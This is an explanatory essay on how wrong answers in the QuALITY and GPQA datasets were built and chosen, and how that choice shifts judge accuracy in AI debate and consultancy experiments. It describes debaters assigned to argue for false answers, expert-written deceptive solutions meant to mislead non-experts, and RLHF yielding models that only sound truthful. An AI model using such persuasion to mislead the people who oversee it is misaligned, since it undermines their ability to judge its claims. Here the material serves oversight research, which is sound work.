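# How the wrong answers in QuALITY and GPQA were built, and what they do to debate results

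## Debate, consultancy and the part played by the wrong answer

In AI safety research, debate is a procedure for getting a true answer out of people or AI systems that know more than the person questioning them. Two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either of them reads the arguments and picks an answer. Researchers often test the procedure on multiple-choice questions, using datasets such as QuALITY, whose questions are about long texts, and GPQA, whose questions are about graduate-level science. One debater defends the correct answer and the other defends a wrong one, which test writers call a distractor. How well a debater can defend a distractor depends partly on how plausible it is.

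Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training language models, rewards the outputs that human raters prefer. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, the training produces models that sound truthful but may not be. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to address this problem. Their proposal depends on it being harder to lie than to refute a lie. An opponent who knows as much as the speaker can point out false claims, so a judge may be able to rely on arguments that he or she could not check alone.

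Testing whether that condition holds requires an experimenter who knows the answer and a judge who doesn't. Multiple-choice datasets are convenient for this because they mark the correct answer and supply wrong ones for a debater to defend. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters chose their own answers, but Michael and colleagues assigned them so that exactly one debater was right every time. In this literature, the "honest debater" is the one assigned the correct answer and the "dishonest debater" is the one assigned the wrong answer, whatever either of them believes.

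### One question argued twice

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them student debaters at New York University, to argue and judge questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY. The judge, who never saw the story, first stated a probability for each of two answers, then read an opening statement from each debater. The judge could then question the debaters for as many rounds as seemed worthwhile. Each debater could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 of verbatim quotation. The interface highlighted real quotations, so the judge knew which words came from the story.

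Consultancy, the procedure that debate is compared with, uses only one adviser. This consultant argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half of the time, and the judge decides whether to believe the consultant. The consultant gets twice as much space as a single debater, so each round contains the same amount of argument as in debate.

One of their questions concerns "The Cool War", a story about a Russian spy named Pashkov, and asks why he sold small arms to the Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as a scapegoat for his own plans, and the wrong answer is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

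The judge starts the debate at 50% for each answer. The honest debater opens with a passage about the arrest of two Cuban agents, in which the Cubans complain that a "fat little Russian" has framed them. The dishonest debater quotes what Pashkov says to the Cubans at the sale: "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The quote is genuine and sounds very much like the motive in the wrong answer. The judge moves to 70% for the wrong answer, partly because of misreading the honest debater's evidence. The honest debater objects, and the judge concedes the point and moves to 60% for the correct answer. In the third round, the honest debater quotes a passage in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, which he had stolen from the Cubans, on the seat of a stolen car, and then a later report that the car was found with the invoice inside. The judge notes that the dishonest debater has contested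 none of this and finishes at 99% for the correct answer.

In the consultancy, the consultant defends the wrong answer and relies on the same line about disturbances. This judge works harder, over eleven speeches. The judge asks what a dishonest debater would cite for the scapegoat answer, and the consultant mentions the Cubans' arrest but calls the argument a tough sell. The judge reads in a long extract from the sale that the invoice went into Pashkov's pocket, but never learns where he left it. The judge then asks for the opening and the ending of the story, gets both, and returns to even odds. The judge finishes at 60% for the wrong answer and remarks that the consultant might be hiding evidence.

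Michael and colleagues picked these transcripts for the contrast, so they can't show which procedure works better on average, but they do show what the wrong answer contributed. The dishonest side had the same real quotation to use in both, but somebody else had a reason to bring up the stolen car only in the debate. If the wrong answer had been that Pashkov needed money, the dishonest side would have had to argue from the two thousand kronor he charges, and the line about disturbances would not have helped.

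### From four options to two

A question in QuALITY has four options, and a debate has room for two. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, give an example that shows what the reduction involves. The question asks how a woman named Sara feels about a Chevrolet advertisement. The options are that she

- thinks it is a last chance to bond with her father,
- is sorry that she did not watch the whole advertisement before reacting,
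- is upset that it glorifies the military, or
- is frustrated at its token use of a Mexican family.

The answer marked correct is that she is sorry. A random guess among the four options is right 25% of the time. For a debate, the experimenter keeps the correct answer and one distractor and drops the other two, which raises the chance rate to 50%.

There are three ways to do this, and they produce three different contests. A debater could defend Sara's anger about the military, or her frustration about the family, or her hopes for her father, and nothing guarantees that these are equally easy to defend or equally believable to somebody who has never read the text. The chance rate is 50% in each case, so it gives no hint of the difference. (Sara's question comes from a small group of miscellaneous texts in QuALITY. The debate experiments with human judges kept to the science fiction, where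 judges can hardly know the answer beforehand.)

Studies differ on which distractor to keep. Michael and colleagues used the best distractor, meaning the wrong option that QuALITY's annotators most often named as the tempting one. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) did the same in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, but replaced the human debaters with large language models. For their human judges, they also read through the pairs and removed questions that no longer made sense with two answers, such as those with an "all of the above" option. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered nine tasks and generally paired the correct answer with a random wrong one. When there are three wrong options, a random draw picks the best distractor only a third of the time. Two studies can therefore both report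 accuracy on two-option QuALITY questions without having given their dishonest debaters equally tempting answers to defend.

### How the studies compute accuracy

In debate, each session contains one defence of the correct answer and one of the wrong answer, and accuracy is the share of sessions in which the judge ends up favouring the correct one. A final probability of 60% on the correct answer counts as much as 99%. To reward honest probabilities, Michael and colleagues also scored each judge by the base-2 logarithm of the final probability on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every decision to continue. Without the penalty, the debate judge above scored about −0.01, and the consultancy judge, who finished with 40% on the correct answer, scored about −1.32. The consultancy judge would have scored higher, at −1, by staying at 50%.

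Consultancy needs more care, because a session contains only one side. Khan and colleagues compute it as follows:

consultancy accuracy = ½ × (accuracy when the consultant holds the correct answer + accuracy when the consultant holds the wrong answer)

Researchers average the judge's accuracy with honest and dishonest consultants, weighting the two equally, because the judge does not know which kind is speaking. A judge who believes every consultant scores 100% with honest ones and 0% with dishonest ones, for an average of 50%, the same as guessing. A judge who rejects everything also averages 50%. Without equal weights, accuracy would depend on the proportion of honest consultants. If nine in ten argued for the correct answer, the judge who believes everything would score 90% without discerning anything. Equal weights also give consultancy the same 50% chance rate as debate, so the two figures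 are comparable.

The studies give honest and dishonest consultants equal weight in different ways. Kenton and colleagues ran every question twice, once with an honest consultant and once with a dishonest one. In their trials with human judges, Khan and colleagues assigned honest and dishonest consultants at random, which left some judges with more dishonest consultants than others. They therefore calculated each judge's accuracy separately for the two kinds of consultant and averaged the results.

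The same average accuracy can come from very different results with honest and dishonest consultants. In an invented example, a judge who is right 95% of the time with honest consultants and 55% with dishonest ones averages 75%, and so does a judge who is right 75% of the time with both. A more tempting distractor should lower accuracy mainly in the dishonest half, by making the consultant's case easier to believe. It could also lower accuracy in the honest half, since a judge who finds the other option attractive may distrust a consultant who is telling the truth. This is a reason to look at the two halves separately whenever a study reports them.

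Researchers also disagree somewhat about whether consultancy is a fair comparison for debate. Michael and colleagues describe it as a worst case of RLHF and accept that a real model might be right more than half of the time. Kenton and colleagues think it is probably a weak baseline for that reason. They would be more impressed if debate clearly beat the naive baseline, which is the judge's accuracy when given only the question and the two options. They also tried open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for whichever answer it would itself have given. This changes the distractor's role, because the consultant defends it only after mistaking it for the correct answer.

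### What the judge lacks

The judge in these experiments can be at a disadvantage in two ways. With an information gap, the debaters can read a source that the judge cannot. QuALITY with the text hidden is the standard case. The stories that Michael and colleagues used averaged about 27,700 characters, and one round of debate could reveal at most 1.8% of that. With a capability gap, everybody sees the same question, but the debaters know more or reason better than the judge. GPQA is used to study this gap. Khan and colleagues describe it as a set of questions written by biology, physics and chemistry experts, with answers that are hard to find on the internet. Kenton and colleagues created the gap by having weaker language models judge a stronger one.

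The gap between debater and judge depends more on the set-up than on the dataset. Kenton and colleagues also ran a version of GPQA in which the debaters, but not the judge, could read an article explaining the answer, which tested a gap in information rather than capability. When they used the same model as judge and debater on the ordinary version, there was no gap in either capability or information.

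An information gap forces the judge to rely on the debaters, whereas a judge who can see the whole problem may solve it alone and ignore the transcript. Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY partly for this reason, and partly because it lets experimenters use their most capable model as the judge. Kenton and colleagues reply that hiding a text is an artificial handicap. Future AI systems will probably exceed their supervisors in mathematics, logic and factual knowledge too, and an experiment with a hidden story does not test for that.

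The two gaps also require different kinds of wrong answer, so a distractor that is excellent for one could be poor for the other. In the QuALITY experiments of Khan and colleagues, a program marks the quotations that match the story, and the judge is told to trust only those. A dishonest debater therefore does best with a distractor that real sentences in the story appear to support. An ordinary GPQA question has no story to quote, so the dishonest debater needs a chain of scientific reasoning that leads to the wrong option and contains no mistake the judge can recognise, even when the opponent points it out.

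### Four ways a wrong option can change accuracy

The choice of wrong option can affect measured accuracy in at least four ways, and the effects may not be equal in debate and consultancy. Changing it might raise or lower both accuracies together, or it might change the gap between them, which most comparisons use.

- It shifts the judge's starting belief, which is the probability the judge gives the correct answer before reading any argument. One judge in the study by Michael and colleagues leaned 55% to 45% towards the correct answer partly because it seemed too clever for a question writer to have invented as a distractor.
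- It gives the dishonest debater more or less evidence to cite, as Pashkov's remark about disturbances did.
- It affects whether a language model will argue for it at all. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and that the best distractor eased the problem; a debater that always concedes would hand the judge a perfect score with no value as evidence.
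- It may be partly right, which makes the label doubtful and can turn a sensible verdict into a recorded error. In surveys after the sessions, the debaters of Michael and colleagues, who had read the stories, rated the marked answer as no better than arguable 13% of the time.

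## How QuALITY's wrong options were written, checked and selected

Twenty-two freelance writers wrote the wrong options that debaters defend in the QuALITY experiments. Pang and colleagues hired them through Upwork, a freelancing platform, after a paid trial in which each candidate wrote ten questions about an unfamiliar passage. Fifteen of the 22 had a degree in English, literature, philosophy, creative writing or education, and eleven had taught English or literature at a high school or college. Three of the researchers graded the trial questions on whether the marked answer was correct, whether the question was answerable and unambiguous, and whether answering it required more than a few sentences of the text. They did not grade the wrong options at this stage, but bonuses and feedback later encouraged the writers to make them tempting.

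### Bonuses and feedback for the writers

Each writer read a whole passage and wrote ten questions about it. Two writers worked on every passage, which therefore began with twenty questions. The writing went on for three rounds. A passage earned the writer $12.50, and each question earned another $1.20 if it met these conditions:

- most validators agreed with the writer's answer,
- most validators rated the question answerable and unambiguous, and
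- most annotators got it wrong when they could see the text for only 45 seconds.

These are essentially the conditions for QuALITY-HARD. Writers collected the bonus on an average of 4.2 questions out of ten.

Writers earned the bonus when hurried readers answered incorrectly, whatever the reason. They could cause these mistakes by writing tempting distractors, or by asking about something so scattered through the story that nobody could find it in 45 seconds. In the second case, readers would have to guess even if none of the three distractors was tempting.

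Pang and colleagues encouraged the writers to make distractors difficult, and after each round they told the writers which distractor the annotators had considered hardest on each question. Their appendix doesn't explain how to write a difficult distractor, though. The suggestions they offered to writers who got stuck were themes for questions, such as characters' feelings and motives, the causes of events, or what would have happened if a character had chosen differently.

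The researchers classified 500 random questions by the reasoning they required. They found that 33.2% involved picking the best description of something, 31.2% involved explaining why something happened, and 27.8% called for interpretation (a question could fall into several categories). A wrong option for a question like this gives a different account of a motive or a mood, and a story of several thousand words will often contain a sentence that seems to fit it. Only 2.2% of the sample were questions about numbers. One is about how many caves two characters had travelled through before a crash, and its options are thirty-seven, forty-seven, thirty and forty. A debater assigned a wrong number will find little in the story to support it unless the same number appears elsewhere in the text.

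Writers also found it easier to write hard questions about some texts than others. Pang and colleagues stopped using transcribed conversations from the Switchboard collection after twelve, because many writers found it very hard to come up with difficult questions about them. The conversations were short, dealt with everyday topics and had no plot twists. Science fiction and other stories from Project Gutenberg worked better. Of the questions on these stories, 54.7% ended up in QuALITY-HARD, compared with 40.0% for articles from the magazine *Slate* and 26.2% for the miscellaneous texts. The debate studies with human judges use the Gutenberg stories, so their questions come from the part of QuALITY where writers most often produced questions that hurried readers got wrong.

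### Forty-five seconds with the text

The hurried readers were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Pang and colleagues tested the reading comprehension of 148 workers and invited the 45 who passed to do both the timed and the untimed checks.

In speed validation, an annotator first read the question and its four options without the passage and with no time limit. The annotator then pressed a button to see the passage for 40 seconds and could skim it or search for keywords. After the passage disappeared, the annotator had five seconds to choose an answer. Five annotators did this for every question. They earned 20 cents for each correct answer and lost nothing for a wrong one, so the instructions recommended making an educated guess when in doubt. Blank answers counted as wrong.

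The annotators do seem to have tried, since they scored 83.8% on easy questions that the researchers mixed in to catch random guessing. They scored 48.2% on the writers' questions. A question went into QuALITY-HARD if no more than two of its five annotators answered it correctly and it also passed the untimed checks.

These annotators were somewhat like debate judges because they had to choose between options without having read the story, but unlike judges, they could search it. They might therefore answer wrongly because of a tempting distractor, a search for the wrong word or a lack of time, and the HARD label covers all three.

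The label also depended on when the annotators saw the question. Their average accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last, probably because they had found better ways to search. If each annotator has a 39.5% chance of answering a question correctly, the chance that at least three of five miss it is 69%. If each has a 58.4% chance, it is 35%. (The chance calculations in this section use elementary probability and do not come from the studies.) A question labeled HARD in the last round had therefore probably met a tougher standard than one labeled HARD in the first.

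### How careful readers named the best distractor

Annotators also answered every question without a time limit, with three annotators per question in the training set and five per question in the development and test sets. Each annotator read the passage, answered its twenty questions and judged, for each one, whether it was answerable and unambiguous, how much of the text a reader would need, and which of the options they had not selected was the best distractor. According to the data documentation by Pang and colleagues, the instructions described the best distractor as an answer "you might be tempted to select if you hadn't read the text very closely".

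For the third prompt, someone who has just read the story has to predict what would tempt a person who hasn't, whereas speed validation records what hurried people actually chose. The annotators also had little reason to think hard about it. They received 50 cents for each question on which their answer and their response to the first prompt both matched the majority, but nothing for matching on the distractor. The researchers checked whether annotators agreed with the majority about distractors, and could in principle disqualify them for it, but applied a lower threshold because the judgement was more subjective. Each page contained 80 prompts, and workers estimated that it took them 50 to 60 minutes. In slides for a 2022 talk, Pang and colleagues put the average reading time for a story at 25 minutes, which leaves roughly 20 to 25 seconds per prompt.

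Agreement on the best distractor was low. Pang and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares how often annotators disagree with how often they would disagree by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The median alpha across passages was 0.71 for answers to the comprehension questions, but only 0.21 for the choice of best distractor.

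An alpha of 0.21 means that two readers would name the same distractor about 41% of the time if chance is calculated over all four option positions, or about 47% if it is calculated over the three distractors. Pang and colleagues do not specify which they used. Two readers picking at random among the three distractors would agree 33% of the time, so careful readers agreed more often than that under either calculation, but any two of them were still more likely to name different distractors.

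A simplified model shows how this affects a label based on three votes. Suppose that on every question one distractor attracts 56% of the votes and the other two split the rest equally, so that two readers agree about 41% of the time. Among three readers, the favourite would get a majority on 59% of questions, one of the other two would get a majority on 25%, and all three readers would choose different distractors on 16%. If agreement were 47%, the favourite would get a majority on 70%. Real questions surely vary more, with an obvious favourite on some and none on others. Still, a study that takes the "best distractor" from three votes is probably using the second or third most tempting option fairly often.

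### Checks on the finished questions

Pang and colleagues kept 6,737 of the 7,620 questions (88.4%). They kept a question only if more than half of its untimed annotators chose the same answer and more than half rated the question answerable and unambiguous. A question could fail the second requirement if annotators reported that two or more options were equally correct. This limits how good a distractor can be, since a question is dropped if most annotators consider a distractor as correct as the marked answer.

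The marked answer came from a vote that combined the annotators' answers with the writer's. In 274 of the 7,620 questions, the marked answer was an option written as a distractor, and the writer's intended answer became a distractor.

To estimate how well people do when they read the whole text, the researchers gave each of 367 questions from 20 random passages to three annotators who had not worked on that passage before. The annotators' majority vote matched the marked answer on 97.0% of the questions outside QuALITY-HARD, which the paper calls EASY, and on 89.1% of the HARD ones. On the remaining HARD questions, about one in nine, some annotators may have fallen for a distractor, and some of the marked answers may be open to dispute, as debaters later found.

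Pang and colleagues also checked whether word overlap gave away the answer, since in some reading tests the correct option is the one that shares the most words with the text. For each option, they calculated the fraction of its words (strictly, its tokens, the units into which software splits a text) that also appear in the article. Choosing the option with the highest fraction was right 26.6% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. The writers evidently drew on the story's language as much for their distractors as for their correct answers. This helps a dishonest debater, who needs passages that mention the right people and things, although sharing words with a story doesn't mean that the story supports the option. The check also doesn't rule out other cues, and the best model that saw only the questions and options scored 43.3%.

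### What the labels would look like if annotators chose at random

Researchers use two of QuALITY's labels, HARD and the vote for best distractor, as evidence that a wrong option is tempting. Both rest on so few answers that random choice would often produce the same outcome, as these calculated figures show.

| Outcome | How often random choice would produce it |
|---|---|
| At least three of five timed annotators answer wrongly | 90% |
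| At least three of five timed annotators choose the same wrong option | 31% |
| At least two of three careful readers name the same best distractor | 78% |
| At least three of five careful readers name the same best distractor | 63% |

A person guessing among four options is wrong three times in four, so a majority of five guessers will nearly always be wrong. Only 49.9% of QuALITY's questions are HARD, which confirms that the annotators as a group were not guessing. But for any single HARD question, the label doesn't distinguish between five people who guessed and five who were drawn to the same distractor. A question can be HARD even when the correct answer is the most popular, as when two annotators choose it and the other three each choose a different distractor.

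If three or more timed annotators choose the same wrong option, that is better evidence, because random guessing would produce this result less than a third of the time. Five answers are still a small sample by the standards of educational testing. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) describes a common guideline that each distractor should attract around 5% of examinees, except on very easy questions. If a distractor attracts exactly 5%, there is a 77% chance that none of five annotators will choose it. Speed validation can therefore identify a very popular distractor, but it cannot distinguish a weak distractor from a useless one.

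There is some evidence that timed annotators and careful readers picked the same wrong options. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early debate experiment that used a draft of QuALITY, which Alicia Parrish also helped create. A wrong option was suitable for the experiment if at least three of five timed annotators had chosen it, if more than half of the careful readers had named it the best distractor, or both. About half of the wrong options used met both criteria.

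If the two groups of annotators had chosen at random and independently, that share would have been about one in ten. Even if the timed annotators had always picked at random among the three distractors, it would have been below one in five. Something must therefore have influenced both the careful readers' predictions and the hurried readers' mistakes, most likely how plausible the option was. The same pool of workers took part in both tasks, which may explain a little of the overlap. The best-distractor label is therefore informative across a large set of questions, though noisy for any single one.

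### How debate studies pick one distractor out of three

Parrish and colleagues kept a question only if at least one wrong option met at least one of their criteria. One question they kept is about what showed the humility of Si Pond, a space pilot. The correct option is that he did not realise people would consider him a celebrity in a bar called the Kudos Room, and the selected distractor is his quaint behaviour at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer who had to defend the distractor quoted a line in which Pond would have preferred a more tangible reward, and argued that he cared nothing for symbols of prestige. The distractor is based on a real event in the story but gives it a meaning that the story does not, so there is plenty to quote in its defence.

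Michael and colleagues counted only the careful readers' votes. They set no minimum number of votes for the winning option, and their description of the rule does not mention ties. Of their questions, 59% came from the training set, with three careful readers each, and 41% came from the development set, with five each. If the readers had voted at random, 28% of the questions would have had no single winner. The real figure should be lower, since the votes carry some information, but on some questions two or three distractors must have tied for the most votes.

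The appendix by Khan and colleagues does not explain how they counted the votes for the best distractor or broke ties. It is much more specific about which questions they accepted:

- every untimed annotator had chosen the correct answer,
- fewer than half of the timed annotators had done so,
- every untimed annotator had rated the question answerable and unambiguous,
- the average rating for how much context the question needed was at least 1.5, where 1 stands for a sentence or two and 2 for at least a long paragraph or two, and
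- the writer's intended answer was the same as the marked one.

The last condition removes questions where a vote had turned the writer's own answer into a distractor. The first, which Michael and colleagues also imposed, ensures that all the votes for best distractor went to wrong options. Annotators chose the best distractor from the options they had not selected as their answer, so anyone who got the question wrong could vote for the correct answer, which could not happen when everybody got it right.

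The first two conditions also favour distractors that fooled nobody who read the story properly, in questions that most hurried readers missed. This makes the marked answer more trustworthy. It also means that the honest debater can usually expect to find decisive evidence in the text, so debates on these questions are a poor guide to cases where the evidence is mixed. Three careful readers are more likely than five to all answer correctly. If each has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, all three will do so 51% of the time and all five 33% of the time.

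Later studies have chosen the wrong option in different ways. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) also used HARD questions and the option that annotators had marked as the best distractor. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) used HARD questions too, but took the wrong option listed immediately after the correct one in the dataset. Unless the question writers tended to put their best distractor there, this is effectively a random choice. The wrong answers that debaters defended in that study may therefore not have been what made the questions hard in QuALITY's sense.

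The rules can select different distractors for the same question. In a hypothetical question with distractors A, B and C, one of the five timed annotators chooses the correct answer, three choose A and one chooses B. Of three careful readers, two name B as the best distractor and one names C. Under the rule of Parrish and colleagues, A qualifies because of the timed mistakes and B because of the votes. The rule of Michael and colleagues selects B, even though three times as many timed annotators chose A. If C follows the correct answer in the dataset, the rule based on order selects C, which no timed annotator chose.

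Parrish and colleagues could check whether such differences affect a judge's accuracy, because they knew which criterion each of their wrong options had met. Their judges had 90 seconds to choose between two answers. Some saw only the passage, some also saw short extracts supporting each answer, and some saw the extracts along with a written argument for each side. The judges' accuracy was as follows.

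| Why the wrong option qualified | Passage only | With extracts | With extracts and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed mistakes only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers' votes only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |
| Both | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |

Judges did worst in every condition against distractors that had qualified only through the votes of careful readers. This is the opposite of what one would expect, particularly in the first column, where judges had only the passage. That task is nearly the same as speed validation, so the options that had misled most of the timed annotators ought to have misled these judges too. Parrish and colleagues have no compelling explanation. They suggest that having more time and only two options may have made it easier to search for the answer, but admit that this does not explain the order of the results. Chance may have played a part, since a distractor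 chosen by three out of five people may owe one of those choices to luck and mislead a smaller share of new readers. The table gives no margins of error. Options that met both criteria were also not the most misleading, as they should have been if each criterion helped identify misleading options.

The differences were no larger when judges read arguments than when they saw only the passage. Parrish and colleagues conclude that the options named by careful readers were probably not easier to argue for. If so, these options lowered accuracy mainly by looking right to the judge. However, each argument was a single statement of at most 500 characters, and neither side could answer the other, so the result may not hold in debates where a dishonest debater has several rounds to find support for a distractor.

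## How GPQA's wrong options were written and checked

GPQA's questions are not about a story, and their wrong options have to look right to someone who can search the internet but lacks training in the subject. Experts in the relevant sciences wrote the dataset's 448 questions, each with four options, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026). Writing and checking the questions cost about $120,000 and took roughly two hours of paid work per question.

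Much less is recorded about how these experts invented their wrong options than about how QuALITY's were written. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, state that the distractors were meant to draw in non-experts. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, state that GPQA's creators took explicit measures against shortcuts that make it possible to find the correct option without seeing the question. Neither paper explains how the writers did this, or mentions any advice on inventing wrong answers, any requirement that all three distractors be tempting, or any vote on which was best. The evidence that GPQA's distractors are plausible therefore comes mostly from how well people and models have done on the questions.

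### Two experts and three non-experts per question

Two other experts in the same field tried to answer each question, and the writer could revise the question once, after the first expert commented. Three non-experts also tried it, with unrestricted web access and large bonuses for correct answers, and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average. Zollicoffer and colleagues report that the non-experts answered 34% of questions correctly and the experts 65%, or 74% after an adjustment.

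The adjustment removes mistakes that the experts recognised. They disagreed with the marked answer 35% of the time, and in a quarter of those cases their comments admitted or described a mistake of their own. A quarter of 35% is about 9%, which raises the 65% to 74%. These expert figures cover every question that GPQA's creators collected, including some they later filtered out. The remaining 26% is a mixture of faulty questions and mistakes that the experts never noticed, and the percentages don't show how much of each there is.

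The non-experts' 34% is only a little above the 25% expected from guessing, but it is weak evidence about the distractors. Suppose that one group of non-experts can work out the answer to 12% of the questions and guesses evenly among the four options on the rest. It will score 34%. Another group might work out 30% but choose the correct answer on only 6% of the rest, because the wrong options are so attractive. It will also score 34%. The distractors hardly matter to the group that guesses, whereas they cause nearly all the mistakes of the other group. (These figures are invented, and the chance calculations below are again elementary probability.)

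### What the Diamond filter selects

GPQA Diamond is a subset of 198 questions with stronger evidence that the marked answer is right. It includes questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts answered wrongly, as well as questions that one expert answered correctly and the other missed through a clear, demonstrable mistake. Zollicoffer and colleagues' description of the subset leaves out the second group.

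The benchmark catalogue labindex gives the experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. If both experts had answered every question correctly, it would be 100%. If at least one of the two was right each time, both were right on about 63% of the questions and only one was right on the other 37%. That split is approximate at best because labindex is a second-hand source, but a figure so far below 100% fits the looser rule, which requires only one correct expert, much better than the strict rule, which requires both.

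The non-expert half of the filter is easy to pass. If three people guess at random among four options, at least two of them will be wrong on 84% of questions. If each has a 34% chance of being right, the figure is 73%. A question that non-experts answer correctly half the time would still pass half the time. The filter makes the set harder for non-experts on average but, like the QuALITY-HARD label, it doesn't show that any distractor was tempting.

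Agreement on one wrong option would again be better evidence than the 34% average, which doesn't show how often two or all three people chose the same wrong option. Three people guessing at random would all choose the same wrong option on only 5% of questions, and at least two would do so on 47%.

The filter selects for a gap in expertise. The non-experts had plenty of time, unlike the hurried readers used to select QuALITY-HARD, so their mistakes are more likely to come from not understanding the subject than from not finding the right page. This suits experiments with a capability gap, but it doesn't ensure that the dishonest debater has a good argument to make.

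### Questions with doubtful answers

Even a Diamond question may have a faulty key (the answer marked as correct), because two experts can agree with it for the wrong reasons. The key can also be usable when the question is badly written. One GPQA question asks for the mathematical description of a quantum state after a certain kind of noise. Its wording confuses the state with the process that acts on it, and one of its formulas is wrong. The first expert still approved of the question, and pointed out that a solver could skip the calculation by testing which options satisfied certain general conditions. In a debate on this question, the honest debater might need only one such test to rule out the wrong option, however convincing the calculation behind it looked.

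In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 20 experts, 17 of whom had completed a PhD in a relevant field, re-examine all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. GPQA includes each question author's explanation of the answer. A language model rewrote these explanations as numbered steps, and the experts accepted, revised or replaced them. Recchia and colleagues marked seven questions (3.5%) as unreliable because their experts disagreed with the questions' authors. For several of the seven, one of GPQA's original validators had also expressed doubt.

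These experts read a worked solution before giving their opinion, so they may have accepted some answers they would not have reached themselves. The 3.5% figure could therefore be too low. labindex cites a higher estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI, that about 8% of Diamond questions, or roughly 16, may be invalid.

Land and Bikel looked for doubtful keys without asking any experts. They collected answers from 114 models on seven benchmarks and described each question with a curve from item response theory, a statistical method developed for human exams:

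probability of matching the key = c + (d − c) × σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the probability of matching the key changes with ability. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, so c is the probability for a very weak model and d is the probability for a very strong one. On an ordinary question, d is close to 1. Land and Bikel fitted each question twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the question if the curve with d at 0 fitted better. In that curve, the probability falls as ability rises, which happens when the stronger models converge on another answer.

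They could fit 165 of the Diamond questions, after excluding those where all the generative models gave the same answer or the most common answer was tied or invalid. They flagged six of the 165, where the stronger models converged on a plausible wrong option.

Each of the six may have a faulty key or a distractor that misleads strong models more often than weak ones. Across the seven benchmarks, 81% of flagged questions had labels that were wrong or open to dispute, compared with 3% of unflagged ones. But Land and Bikel used a language model to classify the labels, and they assumed that GPQA's keys were right because checking them would have required expertise in each subject. The 81% may therefore not apply to the six. Six of 165 is 3.6%, almost the same share as Recchia and colleagues found, although the two groups of questions may not overlap.

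An error in GPQA's answer key would cause more trouble in a debate experiment that uses the distractor strong models find most attractive than in one that picks a distractor at random. If the true answer is marked wrong, a random draw among the three distractors will assign it to the "dishonest" debater a third of the time. Using the distractor that the strongest models choose most often would assign it more often, since strong models would tend to favour the true answer.

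### Wrong options that experts could not defend

Recchia and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on whether GPQA's distractors can be argued for. They wanted a deceptive solution to every Diamond question, partly for use in debate experiments. A language model, gpt-4-1106-preview, drafted an argument for a wrong option, and the experts tried to make its errors harder to spot. The errors had to be subtle enough to deceive a non-expert, even one with time to search the internet and check the calculations, but there also had to be a clear first error that other experts would agree on.

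The experts changed 165 of the 198 drafts (83%) and accepted the other 33 as they were. In 19 cases, Recchia and colleagues changed the answer options themselves, most often because the experts felt they could not write an adequate deceptive argument for the original options. The other changes to the options corrected typos or made them easier to read.

These experts had no opponent and could take their time. If they could not make a decent case for any of the existing wrong options on a question, a dishonest debater would be unlikely to do better against someone who knows the science. Such questions would raise debate accuracy for a reason that has little to do with the judge's skill. But there are at most 19 of them, so the experts found a wrong option they could argue for on at least 90% of Diamond questions.

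The experts needed only one deceptive solution per question, so their work does not show whether the other two distractors were just as easy to defend. A study that draws the wrong option at random could still get a poor one on many questions where the experts had no difficulty. The experts also judged for themselves what would fool a non-expert, and specialists may not remember well what a beginner finds convincing.

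### What the options give away

A distractor can also fail because it looks out of place beside the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues tested several benchmarks for this by training a small language model to pick the correct option without seeing the question. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, the model scored 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. On MMLU-Pro, which uses GPT-4 Turbo to add more wrong options to questions of this type, it scored 41%, compared with 10% for guessing. One MMLU-Pro question asks for a change in entropy, and the correct option is 0 with no unit, while the other nine all have the unit J/K.

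Chandak and colleagues also tested SuperGPQA, an attempt to expand GPQA with the help of language models. The model scored 34%, against a chance rate of 10%. They suspect that options written by language models make shortcuts more common. They cite GPQA's precautions but give no score for GPQA itself, and the SuperGPQA score is a poor substitute because its options come from a different process. GPQA's experts may well have left fewer shortcuts.

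Chandak and colleagues tested what happens when Diamond's options are removed. Two of them spent around five minutes on each of the 198 questions and kept the 126 that seemed specific enough to answer without options and that had only one correct answer. They acknowledge that some of these judgements required subject expertise, so the exact number is uncertain. In the other 72 questions, the options appear to show what kind of answer is wanted or to rule out other answers that would be acceptable.

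On the 126 questions, the models' accuracy fell by more than 20% without the options, and the best models scored 60%. Part of the fall is because the models could no longer guess from a list, but this does not seem to explain all of it. A model that can answer 60% of questions without options and guesses on the rest would score 70% with four options. If the best models fell by as much as the others, they scored at least 75% with the options, even if the 20% is a relative fall rather than a fall in percentage points.

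The models' written responses suggest where the additional help came from. The models usually tried to solve the problem first. If their answer was not among the options, they tried again or went through the options one by one. A model that made a common mistake would choose a distractor that matched the resulting answer, but if no option matched, it could tell that something had gone wrong. At least some of GPQA's distractors must therefore have failed to match the mistakes these models make.

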